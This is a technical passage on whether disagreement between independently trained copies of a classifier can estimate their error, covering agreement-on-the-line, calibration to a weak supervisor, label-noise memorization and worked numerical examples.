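Φ⁻¹(agreement on unfamiliar inputs) = a · Φ⁻¹(agreement on familiar inputs) + b.

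The agreement line requires no labels. The simpler version of the method therefore has three steps:

1. Measure how often pairs of networks agree on both kinds of input, and fit the line to find a and b.
2. Measure each network's accuracy on familiar inputs, using correct labels.
3. Put that accuracy into the accuracy equation, with the same a and b.

CIFAR-10.1 is a later collection of images, gathered in much the same way as CIFAR-10. Baek and colleagues found an agreement line with a = 0.857 and b = −0.205. For a network that is right on 90 percent of CIFAR-10 test images, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. The line maps this to 0.89, or 81.4 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10.1. The accuracy line, which requires labels, gives 80.6 percent.

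A more elaborate version also uses each network's agreement with the others and needs at least three networks. On eight data sets where the points lay close to a line, its accuracy estimates were off by 0.3 to 3.9 percentage points on average. Treating the agreement rate as the accuracy gave errors of 2.6 to 9.0 points.

The method failed on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from different hospitals. Neither accuracies nor agreements lay on a line, and the estimates were off by 5.5 points. But a developer can anticipate this failure, because checking whether the agreements lie on a line requires no labels. No comparable check warns of poor calibration. However, Baek and colleagues have no theorem to explain why the accuracy and agreement lines coincide, and of the kinds of classifier they tested, the lines coincided only for neural networks.

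### Which random choices matter after pretraining

Baek and colleagues mostly studied networks that had trained for a long time on the task. Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large model pretrained on broad data, and adjust it briefly for their task. Copies made this way may be so similar that they keep agreeing even as their accuracy falls.

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested this by training copies that differed in one source of randomness at a time: the random starting weights of the last layer, the order of the training examples, or which random tenth of the training data was used. For images, it trained only a new last layer on top of CLIP, a model pretrained on pictures and their captions. For text, it adjusted all the weights of two small language models, GPT-2 Medium and OPT-125M.

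Only different starting weights in the last layer reliably made the two lines match. The table shows how far the estimates of performance on unfamiliar data were off, as a percentage of the true value:

| What differs between the copies | Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | Questions on Amazon reviews | Questions on Reddit posts | Sentence pairs from another source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer's starting weights | 14.6 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 11.7 |
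| Order of the examples | 37.0 | 10.3 | 9.6 | 15.4 |
| Training examples | 35.9 | 16.2 | 13.9 | 15.5 |

Copies that differed only in the order or choice of examples were less accurate on unfamiliar data than on familiar data but agreed almost as often, so anyone relying on their agreement would have missed much of the drop. What differed between the copies mattered less when training changed all the weights than when it changed only the last layer, and it hardly matters for networks trained at length from scratch.

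This differs from the earlier results on familiar images, where different training examples brought disagreement closest to error. The 2024 study gives two possible reasons for the difference. It measured how agreement changes from familiar to unfamiliar data, not its level on familiar data, and its models received little training on the task. A new seed doesn't guarantee that students sharing pretrained weights will differ in a useful way, because that depends on what the seed changes.

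Agreement-on-the-line also ranks models poorly on some data sets. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 29 unfamiliar data sets with 1,444 trained models. The paper measured the rank correlation between the predicted and true rankings of the models, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The correlation was above 0.7 on 20 of the 29 data sets, including PACS (0.91) and CINIC-10 (0.79). But it was only 0.16 on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. It was negative on Camelyon17 (−0.64) and on the chest X-rays of CheXpert (−0.53), which means the method tended to rank worse models above better ones.

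The CelebA task was to recognise blond hair. Most blond people in the training pictures are women, and the test consisted of blond men. Yu and colleagues explain that models learn to associate blond hair with women and then confidently classify blond men as not blond. Models that have all learned the same misleading pattern can agree on a wrong answer.

### Familiar inputs with wrong labels

In all these experiments the training labels were correct, and the difficulty came from new or disputed inputs. With a weak supervisor, the inputs may be entirely familiar. A student could train on half of a collection of statements and be tested on the other half, which contains the same kinds of statements. But if the supervisor labels a certain kind of false statement as true, every copy of the student can learn that mistake from the training labels.

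This weakens Jiang and colleagues' defence, because their evidence comes from networks trained on correct labels. Agreement-on-the-line doesn't solve the problem either, because it requires a measured accuracy on familiar inputs, and here the developer can measure that only against the supervisor's labels. Wrong labels are also harder to detect than a shift from photographs to sketches, because they don't change the inputs.

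## What disagreement measures when the training labels are wrong

Jiang and colleagues proved that disagreement equals error when the vote shares are calibrated, and their proof does not require the labels to be correct. The theorem still holds if the supervisor's answer W(X) replaces the correct answer Y throughout, including in the calibration condition. Disagreement then equals the misfit, which is the share of inputs on which a copy differs from W(X), rather than the true error. The argument below is derived from the definitions of error, disagreement and misfit. It is not a published result, although researchers have published parts of it for tasks with two possible answers.

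### Copies calibrated to the supervisor

Suppose the vote shares match the supervisor's answers, so that if 70 percent of copies answer yes to each of a group of statements, the supervisor answers yes to 70 percent of that group. In symbols,

P(W(X) = k | pₖ(X) = q) = q, for every answer k and every q from 0 to 1.

The theorem then gives Dis = Mis.

In the earlier example, 80 percent of the copies answer yes to each of 100 statements, so disagreement is 32 percent. If the supervisor answers yes to 80 of the statements, the average copy differs from the supervisor on 32 percent of them, which is its misfit. If yes is correct for only 60 statements, because the supervisor wrongly accepts 20 false ones, the average copy is wrong on 60 × 0.2 + 40 × 0.8 = 44 statements, a true error of 44 percent.

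Disagreement was close to error for image classifiers whose training and test labels came from the same source. A student's training labels come from the supervisor, so by analogy one would expect its disagreement rate to be close to its misfit, the rate at which its answers differ from the supervisor's. The analogy is imperfect, since a student also has knowledge from its earlier training and may stop training before it fits the weak labels. But if the analogy holds, counting disagreements is of little use, because the developer has the supervisor's answers and can count the misfit directly.

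The developer can also check whether the copies are calibrated to the supervisor, which requires no correct answers. The difference between Dis and Mis is again at most the calibration error (CACE), now measured against the supervisor's answers. However, a good result on this check is not reassuring, because copies that pass it perfectly have never unanimously corrected a supervisor mistake. When all copies give the same answer to an input, calibration to the supervisor requires the supervisor to give that answer too, while calibration to the truth requires the answer to be correct. If the supervisor is wrong on any of these inputs, the copies can't meet both requirements.

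For tasks with two possible answers, one can also work out when misfit and true error are the same. Let C be the share of inputs on which the supervisor is wrong and a copy is right, and N the share on which the supervisor is right and a copy is wrong, both averaged over copies. Then

Mis = C + N,
Err = supervisor error − C + N,

and so Err − Mis = supervisor error − 2C.

The two are equal only if the average copy corrects exactly half of the supervisor's mistakes. If the copies are calibrated to the supervisor, their disagreement equals their true error only under the same condition, and it is lower than their true error if the average copy corrects fewer than half. In the example, the supervisor is wrong on 20 statements and the average copy corrects 4 of them, so true error exceeds disagreement by 20 − (2 × 4) = 12 percentage points.

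### What one copy does when another is wrong

Disagreement can be compared with true error without using calibration. Suppose the first of two randomly drawn copies is wrong on a random input. The second copy is right with probability r, gives the same wrong answer with probability s, and gives a different wrong answer with probability 1 − r − s.

Two copies can disagree in three ways:

1. The first copy is wrong and the second is right. This has probability Err · r.
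2. The first copy is right and the second is wrong. This also has probability Err · r, since the copies are interchangeable.
3. Both copies are wrong, with different answers. This has probability Err · (1 − r − s).

Adding these gives

Dis = Err · (2r + 1 − r − s) = Err · (1 + r − s).

This identity holds exactly for any number of possible answers, any training labels and any vote shares. If the copies make any mistakes, disagreement equals true error only when r = s, meaning that when one copy is wrong, another is as likely to be right as to make the same mistake.

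Disagreement reaches its upper limit of twice the error when r is 1, and falls to zero when s is 1.

The identity gives the difference between r and s in the measurements by Jiang and colleagues. For networks with different starting weights, s exceeded r by about 0.09 on CIFAR-10 and about 0.13 on CIFAR-100. For CIFAR-10 networks trained on different images, r exceeded s by about 0.04. For the networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons, s exceeded r by 0.69, so when one network misclassified a cartoon, the other gave the same wrong answer at least 69 percent of the time.

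A weak supervisor can have the same effect on familiar inputs. If every copy learns a mistake from the labels, the copies will all be wrong in the same way on inputs of that kind, which raises s and lowers r. How much this matters depends on which mistakes students learn. Burns and colleagues found that students often learned a weak model's errors but not random errors.

### Tasks with two possible answers

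When there are only two answers, two copies that are both wrong must agree, so s = 1 − r and the identity becomes Dis = 2r · Err. Disagreement then equals true error only if r is one half, which is the earlier condition that each copy shares half its mistakes with the other.

That condition follows from a formula used in research on majority votes. *Self-Bounding Majority Vote Learning Algorithms* (Viallard, Germain and colleagues, 2021) credits the formula to Lacasse and colleagues. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Blum and Mitchell) gives a version for two classifiers with different error rates, in which the agreement rate is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, plus twice the rate at which both are wrong.

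It helps to look at the inputs one at a time. Let p be the share of copies that are wrong on some input. The average error on that input is p and the disagreement rate is 2p(1 − p), so the difference is

p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1).

Averaged over all inputs, this gives

Err − Dis = average of p(2p − 1).

The table shows how much different inputs contribute (all figures in percent):

| Copies that are wrong | Error | Disagreement | Error minus disagreement |
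|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 25 | 37.5 | −12.5 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 75 | 75 | 37.5 | +37.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | +100 |

Disagreement can understate the true error by a lot but overstate it by at most 12.5 points. That maximum occurs on an input that a quarter of the copies get wrong. On an input that every copy gets wrong, error exceeds disagreement by 100 points. At least eight inputs on which a minority of copies is wrong are needed to offset each such input and make disagreement equal error overall.

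As in the earlier proof, calibration to the correct answers produces this balance within each group of inputs with the same vote share. But nothing in its own group can cancel a unanimous mistake's contribution, because the other unanimous inputs contribute either zero or +100.

In the table, copies disagree equally often when 25 percent of them are wrong and when 75 percent are, so disagreement alone doesn't determine the error rate. Platanios and colleagues point out that, more generally, changing every classifier's error rate from e to 1 − e leaves all the agreement rates unchanged. They rule out the higher error rates by assuming that every classifier is better than chance.

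Training more copies hardly narrows the range of possible error rates. At 20 percent disagreement, two copies leave a range of 10 to 90 percent. With unlimited copies, the rule that Dis is at most 2 · Err · (1 − Err) narrows this only to between 11.3 and 88.7 percent. Platanios and colleagues explain why by counting equations. N classifiers have 2ᴺ − 1 unknown error rates, one for each classifier and one for each group that might err together, but only 2ᴺ − N − 1 agreement rates from which to infer them. This always leaves N too few equations. Ten copies, for example, give 1,013 equations for 1,023 unknowns.

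### Students that stay close to their supervisor

Two inequalities, which hold for any number of possible answers, show why a student that closely imitates its supervisor can't satisfy the equality.

Whenever two copies give different answers, at least one of them differs from the supervisor. Disagreement is therefore at most the sum of the two copies' misfits:

Dis ≤ 2 · Mis.

Whenever the supervisor is wrong, a copy is either wrong too or differs from the supervisor. The supervisor's error is therefore at most the sum of the copy's error and its misfit, which rearranges to

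Err ≥ supervisor error − Mis.

Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 25 percent of inputs and each student differs from it on 2 percent. Any two students then disagree on at most 4 percent of inputs, but each is wrong on at least 23 percent. A developer who used the disagreement rate to estimate a student's error rate would get at most about a sixth of the true figure.

If Dis = Err, the inequalities together imply that supervisor error − Mis can't exceed 2 · Mis, so Mis must be at least a third of the supervisor error. If the supervisor is wrong on 25 percent of inputs, a student whose misfit is below 8.3 percent must have a higher error rate than disagreement rate. A developer can measure the misfit but usually has only a rough estimate of the supervisor's error, perhaps from similar tasks with known answers. That estimate may be enough when the misfit is very small.

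A larger misfit makes the equality possible but doesn't guarantee it, and it isn't always a good sign, though some theoretical work connects misfit with improvement. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) measures a student's gain over its supervisor by the misfit between them, and argues that something similar should hold at least partly in classification. It cites as evidence results by Burns and colleagues, in which a training method that discouraged imitation lowered agreement with the supervisor and made the student more accurate. Mulgund and Pabbaraju extend the relation to classification in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025), where they score models by the probabilities they assign to the answers.

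Their result applies when any mixture of two models the student could learn is also a model it could learn. This is often untrue in practice, so they also prove a version for mixtures of several students, with an extra error term that shrinks as the number of students grows. No such general relation holds for plain counts of wrong answers. Err equals supervisor error − Mis only if every departure from the supervisor corrects a mistake, and it equals supervisor error + Mis if every departure is a new mistake.

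### A thousand inputs

An invented example brings these quantities together. Train many copies on one supervisor's labels for a task with two answers, and test them on 1,000 new inputs. The table gives the average number of errors, departures from the supervisor and disagreements in each group:

| Inputs | Supervisor | Copies | Errors | Departures from supervisor | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
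| 120 | wrong | all repeat the mistake | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 | wrong | all correct the mistake | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| 100 | right | half right, half wrong | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 700 | right | all right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | wrong on 200 | | 170 | 130 | 50 |

True error is 17 percent, misfit 13 percent and disagreement 5 percent. The student is somewhat better than its supervisor, which is wrong on 20 percent of inputs. But a developer who used disagreement to estimate the student's error would think it was wrong less than a third as often as it is.

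When one copy is wrong, another is right only about 15 percent of the time and makes the same mistake about 85 percent of the time. The formula for two answers shows that the entire gap of 12 percentage points comes from the 120 shared mistakes. Inputs on which the copies split evenly or are all right contribute nothing to it.

The copies all give the same answer on 900 inputs. If they were calibrated, all 900 answers would be correct, but 120 are wrong, so the unanimous answers are right only 87 percent of the time. The calibration error (CACE) is 0.24, twice the actual gap between error and disagreement. The copies aren't calibrated to the supervisor either, because on 80 inputs they all give the same answer and it differs from the supervisor's label. This is why disagreement matches neither the true error nor the misfit.

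A majority vote of the copies would not remove the shared mistakes. *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (Germain, Lacasse and colleagues, 2015) describes the opposite extreme, in which slightly fewer than half of the voters are wrong on every input. Each voter is barely better than chance, but the vote is always right because the voters make up for one another's errors. This can't happen on the 120 inputs, where all the copies are wrong.

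### Why unanimous answers are ambiguous

Disagreement is zero both when all copies get an input right and when all copies get it wrong, and the developer can't tell these cases apart by checking the supervisor's answers. In the example, the copies all agree with the supervisor on 820 inputs, and the developer can't distinguish the 120 shared mistakes from the 700 correct answers. On another 80 inputs, the copies agree with each other but not with the supervisor, and the developer can't tell which answer is right.

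The answers of a hundred copies are not independent, because the copies were trained on the same labels and often started from the same pretrained weights. If the shared labels or weights lead one copy to a wrong answer, they may well lead the others to it too. The number of copies is therefore not in itself a good reason to trust them over a single supervisor.

Changing the correct answers on these 200 inputs, while leaving every model's answers alone, gives four possible situations (in percent):

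| The 120 inputs | The 80 inputs | Supervisor error | True error | Misfit | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor and copies wrong | Copies right | 20 | 17 | 13 | 5 |
| Supervisor and copies wrong | Supervisor right | 12 | 25 | 13 | 5 |
| Supervisor and copies right | Copies right | 8 | 5 | 13 | 5 |
| Supervisor and copies right | Supervisor right | 0 | 13 | 13 | 5 |

The developer observes the same thing in all four rows, but the true error ranges from 5 to 25 percent. The student is better than its supervisor in two rows and worse in the other two. In the third row, the copies share no mistakes, so disagreement equals true error. In the fourth row, the supervisor is always right, so true error equals misfit.

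Li and Cai describe a similar ambiguity among several weak supervisors that predict numbers. Adding any amount to the correct answer and subtracting it from every supervisor's error leaves all the labels unchanged. The supervisors' disagreements therefore show how their errors differ, but not the error they have in common.

Platanios and colleagues try to get around such problems by assuming that the classifiers' mistakes are as independent as the observed agreement allows. They tested this on NELL, a system that learns to sort noun phrases into categories such as "river" or "fruit". Its four classifiers rely on different evidence, such as a phrase's spelling or the verbs near it. The error rates estimated this way were off by only 0.49 percentage points on average, even though the classifiers' mistakes were far from independent.

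Copies trained on one supervisor's labels are a much worse fit for this assumption. If two copies have the same error rate and disagree on 5 percent of inputs, their mistakes would be fully independent if that rate were 2.6 percent, so the method would give that as its estimate. The true error rate in the example is 17 percent. The estimate is too low because the method assumes away the mistakes the copies share.

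### Trusted labels on unanimous inputs

A small number of correct labels resolves the ambiguity, and the developer can choose which inputs to label. A correct label changes the estimate of the average error most on an input where all the copies agree, because the error there is either 0 or 100 percent. If there are two possible answers and the copies split 70 to 30, the error is either 30 or 70 percent. If they split evenly, half the copies are wrong whichever answer is correct, so a correct label doesn't change the estimate.

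In the example, the developer would draw unanimous inputs at random, obtain trusted labels for them and count how often the copies are wrong. Write u for the share of unanimous answers that are wrong. Since 90 percent of the inputs are unanimous and the rest are evenly split,

Err = 0.9 · u + 0.1 · 0.5.

The true value of u is 120/900, or 13.3 percent, which gives the true error of 17 percent. With 100 trusted labels, the developer would find about 13 mistakes, and the estimated error would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points, precise enough to rule out an error of 5 percent with some confidence. Detecting that shared mistakes exist takes fewer labels, since the chance of finding none among 30 random unanimous inputs is about 1.4 percent.

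If the developer finds no mistakes in a sample of 100 unanimous answers, they can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 3 percent of all the unanimous answers are wrong.

Most of the information here comes from the trusted labels rather than the disagreement count. If the developer instead drew inputs from all 1,000 and graded every copy on each, about 124 labels would give the same precision as 100 labels on unanimous inputs. Knowing where the copies disagree therefore saves about a fifth of the labels in this example, and would save more if the copies split evenly more often.

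Finding out whether the student is better than its supervisor requires different labels. The student and the supervisor are equally right or wrong on the 820 inputs where every copy gives the supervisor's answer, so only the other 180 matter for the comparison. With correct labels for those 180, the developer would find that the student gains 80 right answers on the unanimous inputs and loses 50 on average on the split ones, a net improvement of 3 percentage points. The smaller the improvement, the more labels the developer needs. In the setting that Li and Cai study, halving the difference between student and supervisor quadruples the number of labels needed to tell which is better.

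Random checking can also miss mistakes confined to a rare kind of input. If one kind makes up 1 percent of the unanimous inputs, a random sample of 100 contains none of it about 37 percent of the time. Missing these mistakes matters little for the average error but may matter a great deal if the inputs are important. Li and Cai raise the same problem for rare cases that randomly chosen labels never cover. A developer who suspects a particular weakness in the supervisor should therefore deliberately sample inputs that may expose it, and weight the results by how common those inputs are.

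The trusted labels also have to come from someone who doesn't share the supervisor's misconceptions. If the person checking the unanimous answers makes the same 120 mistakes, they will mark all of those answers correct. The estimate of u is then zero, and the estimated error is 5 percent, the same as the disagreement rate.

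## Image classifiers trained on deliberately mislabelled data

When researchers deliberately mislabel training images, they know which labels are wrong and can check whether networks repeat the mistakes on new images. Nakkiran and Bansal found in several such experiments in 2020 that networks trained until they fit every label repeated the mistakes on new images at about the same rate as in the training labels.

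### Cats labelled as objects

In their first experiment, they relabelled the CIFAR-10 photographs as either "animal" or "object", but gave each cat the label "object" with a probability of 30 percent. Cats make up a tenth of the collection, so only about 3 percent of all the labels were wrong. The trained network (a WideResNet-28-10) called roughly 30 percent of the test cats objects and classified the other animals much as before, even though the labels didn't identify which animals were cats.

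Because 70 percent of the cats in the training data were labelled as animals, a classifier that maximized accuracy would label every cat an animal. The network behaved more like a sampler, giving each label about as often as it appeared in the training data for cats.

In the second experiment, Nakkiran and Bansal relabelled images from one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes as another class with probability p, and varied p from 0 to 1. A classifier that always chose the more common label would mislabel none of that class's test images when p was below one half and all of them when p was above it. The network mislabelled a fraction close to p across the whole range.

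In a third experiment, images in each class kept their correct label 50 percent of the time, received one wrong label 30 percent of the time, and received another 20 percent of the time. On test images, the network confused the same classes at about the same rates. Decision trees behaved similarly on tasks such as classifying wines and mushrooms.

### Which groups a network can tell apart

These results depend on whether the network can recognise the group that the mistakes affect. Nakkiran and Bansal call a group distinguishable if the same kind of classifier would learn to recognise it in new inputs when trained on the same number of examples labelled by group. They conjecture that if a group is distinguishable, a classifier that fits all its training labels will give each answer for new inputs in the group about as often as that answer appears in the group's training labels.

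The WideResNet can tell cats from other animals, and it misclassifies only about 4 percent of test images when trained on the ordinary CIFAR-10 labels. A simpler network with three fully connected hidden layers misclassifies 37 percent and can't properly separate cats from dogs. It therefore can't treat cats differently, and the first experiment's result doesn't hold for it.

The conjecture concerns rates within a group and doesn't predict which cats a network will get wrong, but the disagreement rate depends on whether the copies get the same cats wrong. If every copy labelled the same 30 percent of cats as objects, the copies would never disagree about cats.

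### From the rate of mistakes to disagreement

Nakkiran and Bansal suspect that a stronger, pointwise version of the conjecture also holds. Under this version, for any given cat, about 30 percent of networks each trained on a fresh sample of the mislabelled data would call it an object.

Nakkiran and Bansal tested it with 100 kernel classifiers on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Each classifier trained on 5,000 random digits, in which zeros had a 40 percent chance of being labelled "one". For each test digit, they compared the classifiers' answers with the probabilities of the labels. The average distance was 0.036, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. This is encouraging, but only about a tenth of the test digits are zeros, so the average mostly reflects digits whose labels were never changed. Nakkiran and Bansal call the evidence preliminary.

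Suppose the pointwise conjecture is true, and two copies train on independent samples of the mislabelled data. Each copy is then wrong on an affected input with probability p, independently of the other. If there is only one wrong answer they can give, their disagreement rate is again 2p(1 − p). The last column of the table gives the disagreement rate if the mistakes instead fall evenly on nine wrong answers. These figures are calculations that rest on the conjecture, and they leave out the mistakes that networks make even with correct labels (all in percent):

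| Chance p of a mistake | True error | Disagreement, one wrong answer | Disagreement, nine wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 18 | 19 |
| 30 | 30 | 42 | 50 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 72 |
| 90 | 90 | 18 | 90 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 89 |

When only one wrong answer is possible, the disagreement rate is higher than the error rate if p is below one half and lower if p is above it. When the labels are always wrong in the same way, the copies are always wrong and never disagree.

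Mistakes spread over many answers are less dangerous for the estimate, because two copies that are both wrong will usually give different answers. Disagreement then overstates the error until p reaches 90 percent, when the labels are random and the disagreement and error rates are equal.

In the cat experiment, the relabelling would add 3 percentage points to the error over all test images and 4.2 points to the disagreement rate. In the experiment with two wrong labels per class, the error would be 50 percent and the disagreement rate would be 62 percent, as it is for any three-way split of 50, 30 and 20 percent.

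A year earlier, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2019) had derived the same formula for a different comparison. In *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels*, they split a mislabelled data set in half, trained a network on one half and compared its answers with the labels of the other, mistakes included. If a share ε of the labels is wrong and each class is only ever mislabelled as one other class, they derive a match rate of (1 − ε)² + ε², the same rate at which two independently trained copies would agree in the table.

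If the mislabelled data are treated as a weak supervisor's answers, the mismatch Chen and colleagues measured is the misfit. Disagreement therefore equals misfit here, as it should when copies are calibrated to their supervisor, and neither equals the true error unless p is 0 or one half. Chen and colleagues also estimate the share of wrong labels from the mismatch, using their formula for mistakes that spread evenly over the classes. If each class had only one possible wrong label, a mismatch of 42 percent would fit an error of either 30 or 70 percent, so a developer would also have to assume that most labels are correct.

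### When every copy sees the same wrong labels

Students of a weak supervisor normally share one training set, a case the table doesn't cover. Two copies of a model trained on the same mislabelled cat images may misclassify the same new cat images.

The nearest-neighbour classifier is the extreme example. It copies its answers from the training labels, so it repeats their mistakes at about the rate p. But it involves no randomness, so two copies with the same training set never disagree, whatever their error is.

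One can work out what happens between these extremes. Fix the training set, and let q be the chance that a copy with a new seed is wrong on a particular affected input. The average of q over the affected inputs is the error rate p, but q may be high for some inputs and low for others. With one possible wrong answer, the disagreement rate is the average of 2q(1 − q), which equals

2p(1 − p) − 2 · Var(q),

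where Var(q) is the variance of q across the affected inputs. The more the shared training set determines which inputs the copies get wrong, the larger this variance is and the less the copies disagree.

Sharing a training set lowers disagreement between copies. When p is below one half, disagreement would otherwise be higher than the error, so this reduction could happen to make the two match. At p = 0.3, they would match if, for example, 5.5 percent of copies were wrong on each of half the cats and 54.5 percent on each of the other half, but nothing obvious would produce such a match. When p is above one half, disagreement is already lower than the error, and sharing a training set lowers it further.

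Nakkiran and Bansal remark that, for neural networks and decision trees, retraining on the same examples with new random starting points had much the same effect as drawing new examples. That would make this variance small for real networks, but they give no figures.

Attri and Guth ran a more direct test in *Memorization in image classification* (October 2026). They gave all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images labels drawn at random from the ten classes, then trained 20 networks on the same labels from different starting weights. The networks ended up giving nearly identical answers on the training images, but on test images they increasingly disagreed as training went on, even as each became more confident.

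Attri and Guth also report that networks with different starting weights spread their answers to a test image evenly over the ten classes. Disagreement and error would then both be 90 percent, as in the table, even though the networks were trained on the same wrong labels. This result rules out the idea that the networks look up the most similar training image using a shared measure of similarity, because they would then have agreed on the test images.

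The result for labels with no pattern at all may not carry over to labels that are mostly right. Kaplun, Malach and colleagues provide some evidence on this in *Knowledge Distillation* (2022). They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a fixed 20 percent of labels wrong in a way that depended on the class. For example, some cats were labelled as dogs. A single network classified 81.3 percent of the test images correctly, and a vote of ten networks classified 87.8 percent correctly.

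If the ten networks had all made the same mistakes, voting wouldn't have helped. If each had independently repeated the wrong labels on 20 percent of images, the vote would have repeated them on only about 2 percent. The vote was wrong on 12.2 percent, but many of those were probably mistakes the networks would have made even with correct labels, since Nakkiran and Bansal's ResNet18 networks were wrong on about 8 percent of images after training on correct labels. So the ten networks probably didn't share most of the mistakes that came from the wrong labels. The evidence is indirect, because accuracies alone don't determine how often two networks disagree, and Kaplun and colleagues used overlapping training sets as well as identical ones.

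In their theory, which assumes separate training sets, voting works only if the correct label is more common than the wrong one for each kind of input. The number of networks they prove sufficient grows with the inverse square of the difference between the two labels' frequencies. That difference is 40 percentage points when 30 percent of labels are wrong, but only 10 points when 45 percent are wrong, so the guarantee then requires 16 times as many networks. Above 50 percent, voting makes things worse because most networks choose the wrong label.

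### Copies memorize random mistakes at different times

In *The Dynamic of Consensus in Deep Networks*, Shwartz, Stern and Weinshall (2022) tracked when each network learned each label. They trained ten DenseNets (another kind of image network) on the same CIFAR-10 images, with 20 percent of the labels wrong. After every pass through the data, they counted how many of the ten gave each training image its assigned label.

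For correctly labelled images, the count usually jumped from near zero to near ten, because the networks all learned a given image at about the same time. They learned the wrong labels later and at different times. At any moment, the counts for mislabelled images were roughly what they would be if each network had memorized the labels independently.

The networks' agreement on the training images rises at first, falls as they begin to memorize wrong labels, and can rise again as they finish memorizing them. Attri and Guth saw the same temporary divergence in 2026. In the experiments by Shwartz and colleagues, agreement on the training images fell when test accuracy fell. A drop in agreement could help a developer decide when to stop training, since measuring it requires no labels beyond those the networks were trained on.

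That pattern concerns training images. On new images, disagreement can remain high even after every network has memorized every label, as Attri and Guth found. Shwartz and colleagues prove a result about new inputs, but for linear regression, which predicts numbers. They show that if further training makes every model in a large group worse on new inputs, the models' predictions on those inputs also move further apart. The proof assumes that the models share their training data and have already trained for a long time in small steps.

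Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, show the same difference between training and new inputs. They trained networks on MNIST with random wrong labels and measured how much a network's answers depended on those labels, beyond what the true digit explained. This dependence grew over training for the training images but stayed near zero for held-out images with newly drawn wrong labels. This matches theory, because no network can predict a random draw. A network can memorize that a particular 7 is labelled 3, but it can generalize only the frequency of such errors to other 7s.

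### Random mistakes and mistakes with a pattern

Shwartz and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the wrong labels. With symmetric noise, a mislabelled image receives any of the other classes at random. With asymmetric noise, each class has one fixed wrong label, so a mislabelled cat might always be labelled a dog. The cats to mislabel are still chosen at random, so asymmetric noise is only partly systematic.

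They used the differences in timing to detect wrong labels, by flagging training images whose assigned labels the networks learned late or at different times. The table gives their F1 scores on CIFAR-10, where 1 means that the method flagged every mislabelled image and no others:

| Share of labels that are wrong | Symmetric, one network | Symmetric, ten networks | Asymmetric, one network | Asymmetric, ten networks |
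|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| 20% | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| 40% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.81 |

The method was always worse at finding asymmetric label errors than symmetric ones, though extra networks helped a great deal when asymmetric errors were rare. On CIFAR-100 with 40 percent asymmetric noise, ten networks scored 0.62, compared with 0.93 for symmetric noise.

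Mistakes in real data sets may be harder still to detect. Earlier researchers estimated that about 38 percent of the labels in Clothing1M, a collection of a million pictures of clothes, are wrong. Shwartz and colleagues found that long training on it hardly reduced test accuracy, and their method estimated that only 17 percent of the labels were wrong. On Animal-10N, a collection of easily confused animals, their estimate of 7.8 percent was close to the accepted 8 percent. Clothing1M may differ because many of its mistakes follow patterns that networks learn as easily as the correct labels, but these figures can't establish that.

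A systematic mistake can also consist of avoiding the right answer. When Baygorrea and Gomes replaced every MNIST label with a randomly chosen wrong digit, test accuracy fell to 0.5 percent, far below the 10 percent expected from guessing. The networks had learned enough about each digit to avoid the correct answer. If copies chose independently and evenly among the nine wrong digits, two copies would disagree on 89 percent of images, which is fairly close to their true error of 99.5 percent. Disagreement can therefore stay high despite a systematic mistake if the mistake doesn't lead the copies to one particular wrong answer.

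### Stopping early, and fitting wrong labels without repeating them

All the calculations above assume that the network fits its training labels, but developers can prevent this. In the cat experiment, a network that stopped training early had not yet learned to label 30 percent of the training cats as objects, and it didn't label 30 percent of the test cats that way either. Nakkiran and Bansal followed another network through training on labels with random confusions between classes. At each stage, it made the same kinds of mistakes on training and test images at nearly the same rates. Kernel classifiers with stronger regularization, which penalizes complicated solutions, likewise fitted fewer of the wrong labels and made fewer of the same errors on new digits.

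Stopping early works if the network learns the correct labels before the wrong ones. It can't help when every cat is labelled an object, because the training set contains no correctly labelled cats. It doesn't always help with random mistakes either. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) gave some of the cats and dogs in a training set random labels and used the same labels for all ten seeds. The larger and deeper networks reached their lowest test error only after they had memorized all the random labels.

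A classifier can fit every wrong label in its training data and still rarely repeat those mistakes on new inputs. Nikolaou (2026) compares five such classifiers in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, using an artificial two-class task where 15 percent of labels are wrong on average. One memorizes the label of each training input but classifies new inputs by a majority vote among similar examples. Because most labels are correct, the vote is almost always right.

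Copies of this learner rarely disagree with each other and are rarely wrong, so their disagreement rate is close to their true error rate. It can be far below the rate at which they differ from the supplied labels, which is about 15 percent on new inputs. In this case, the disagreement rate is the better estimate of true error for a developer to use. Copies of a single decision tree disagree much more, because each tree's answers depend on which wrong labels were in its training data.

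Nikolaou proves that disagreement between independently trained models bounds a classifier's excess error from above and below. Excess error is how much more often the classifier differs from the supplied labels than the best possible classifier would. On 15 real data sets with wrong labels, Nikolaou used a measure closely related to disagreement to choose between models. Choosing this way lost 60 percent less accuracy, relative to the best model, than choosing with held-out labels.

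This method trains the two models on separate halves of the data. A developer with a weak supervisor can easily do the same, because the supervisor can label as many inputs as needed. But training on separate halves removes only the mistakes that depend on which examples a model saw. If the supervisor is wrong about a whole group of inputs, both halves contain the same mistake. Nikolaou lists asymmetric noise as a case where the measure fails.

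### A supervisor whose mistakes depend on the input

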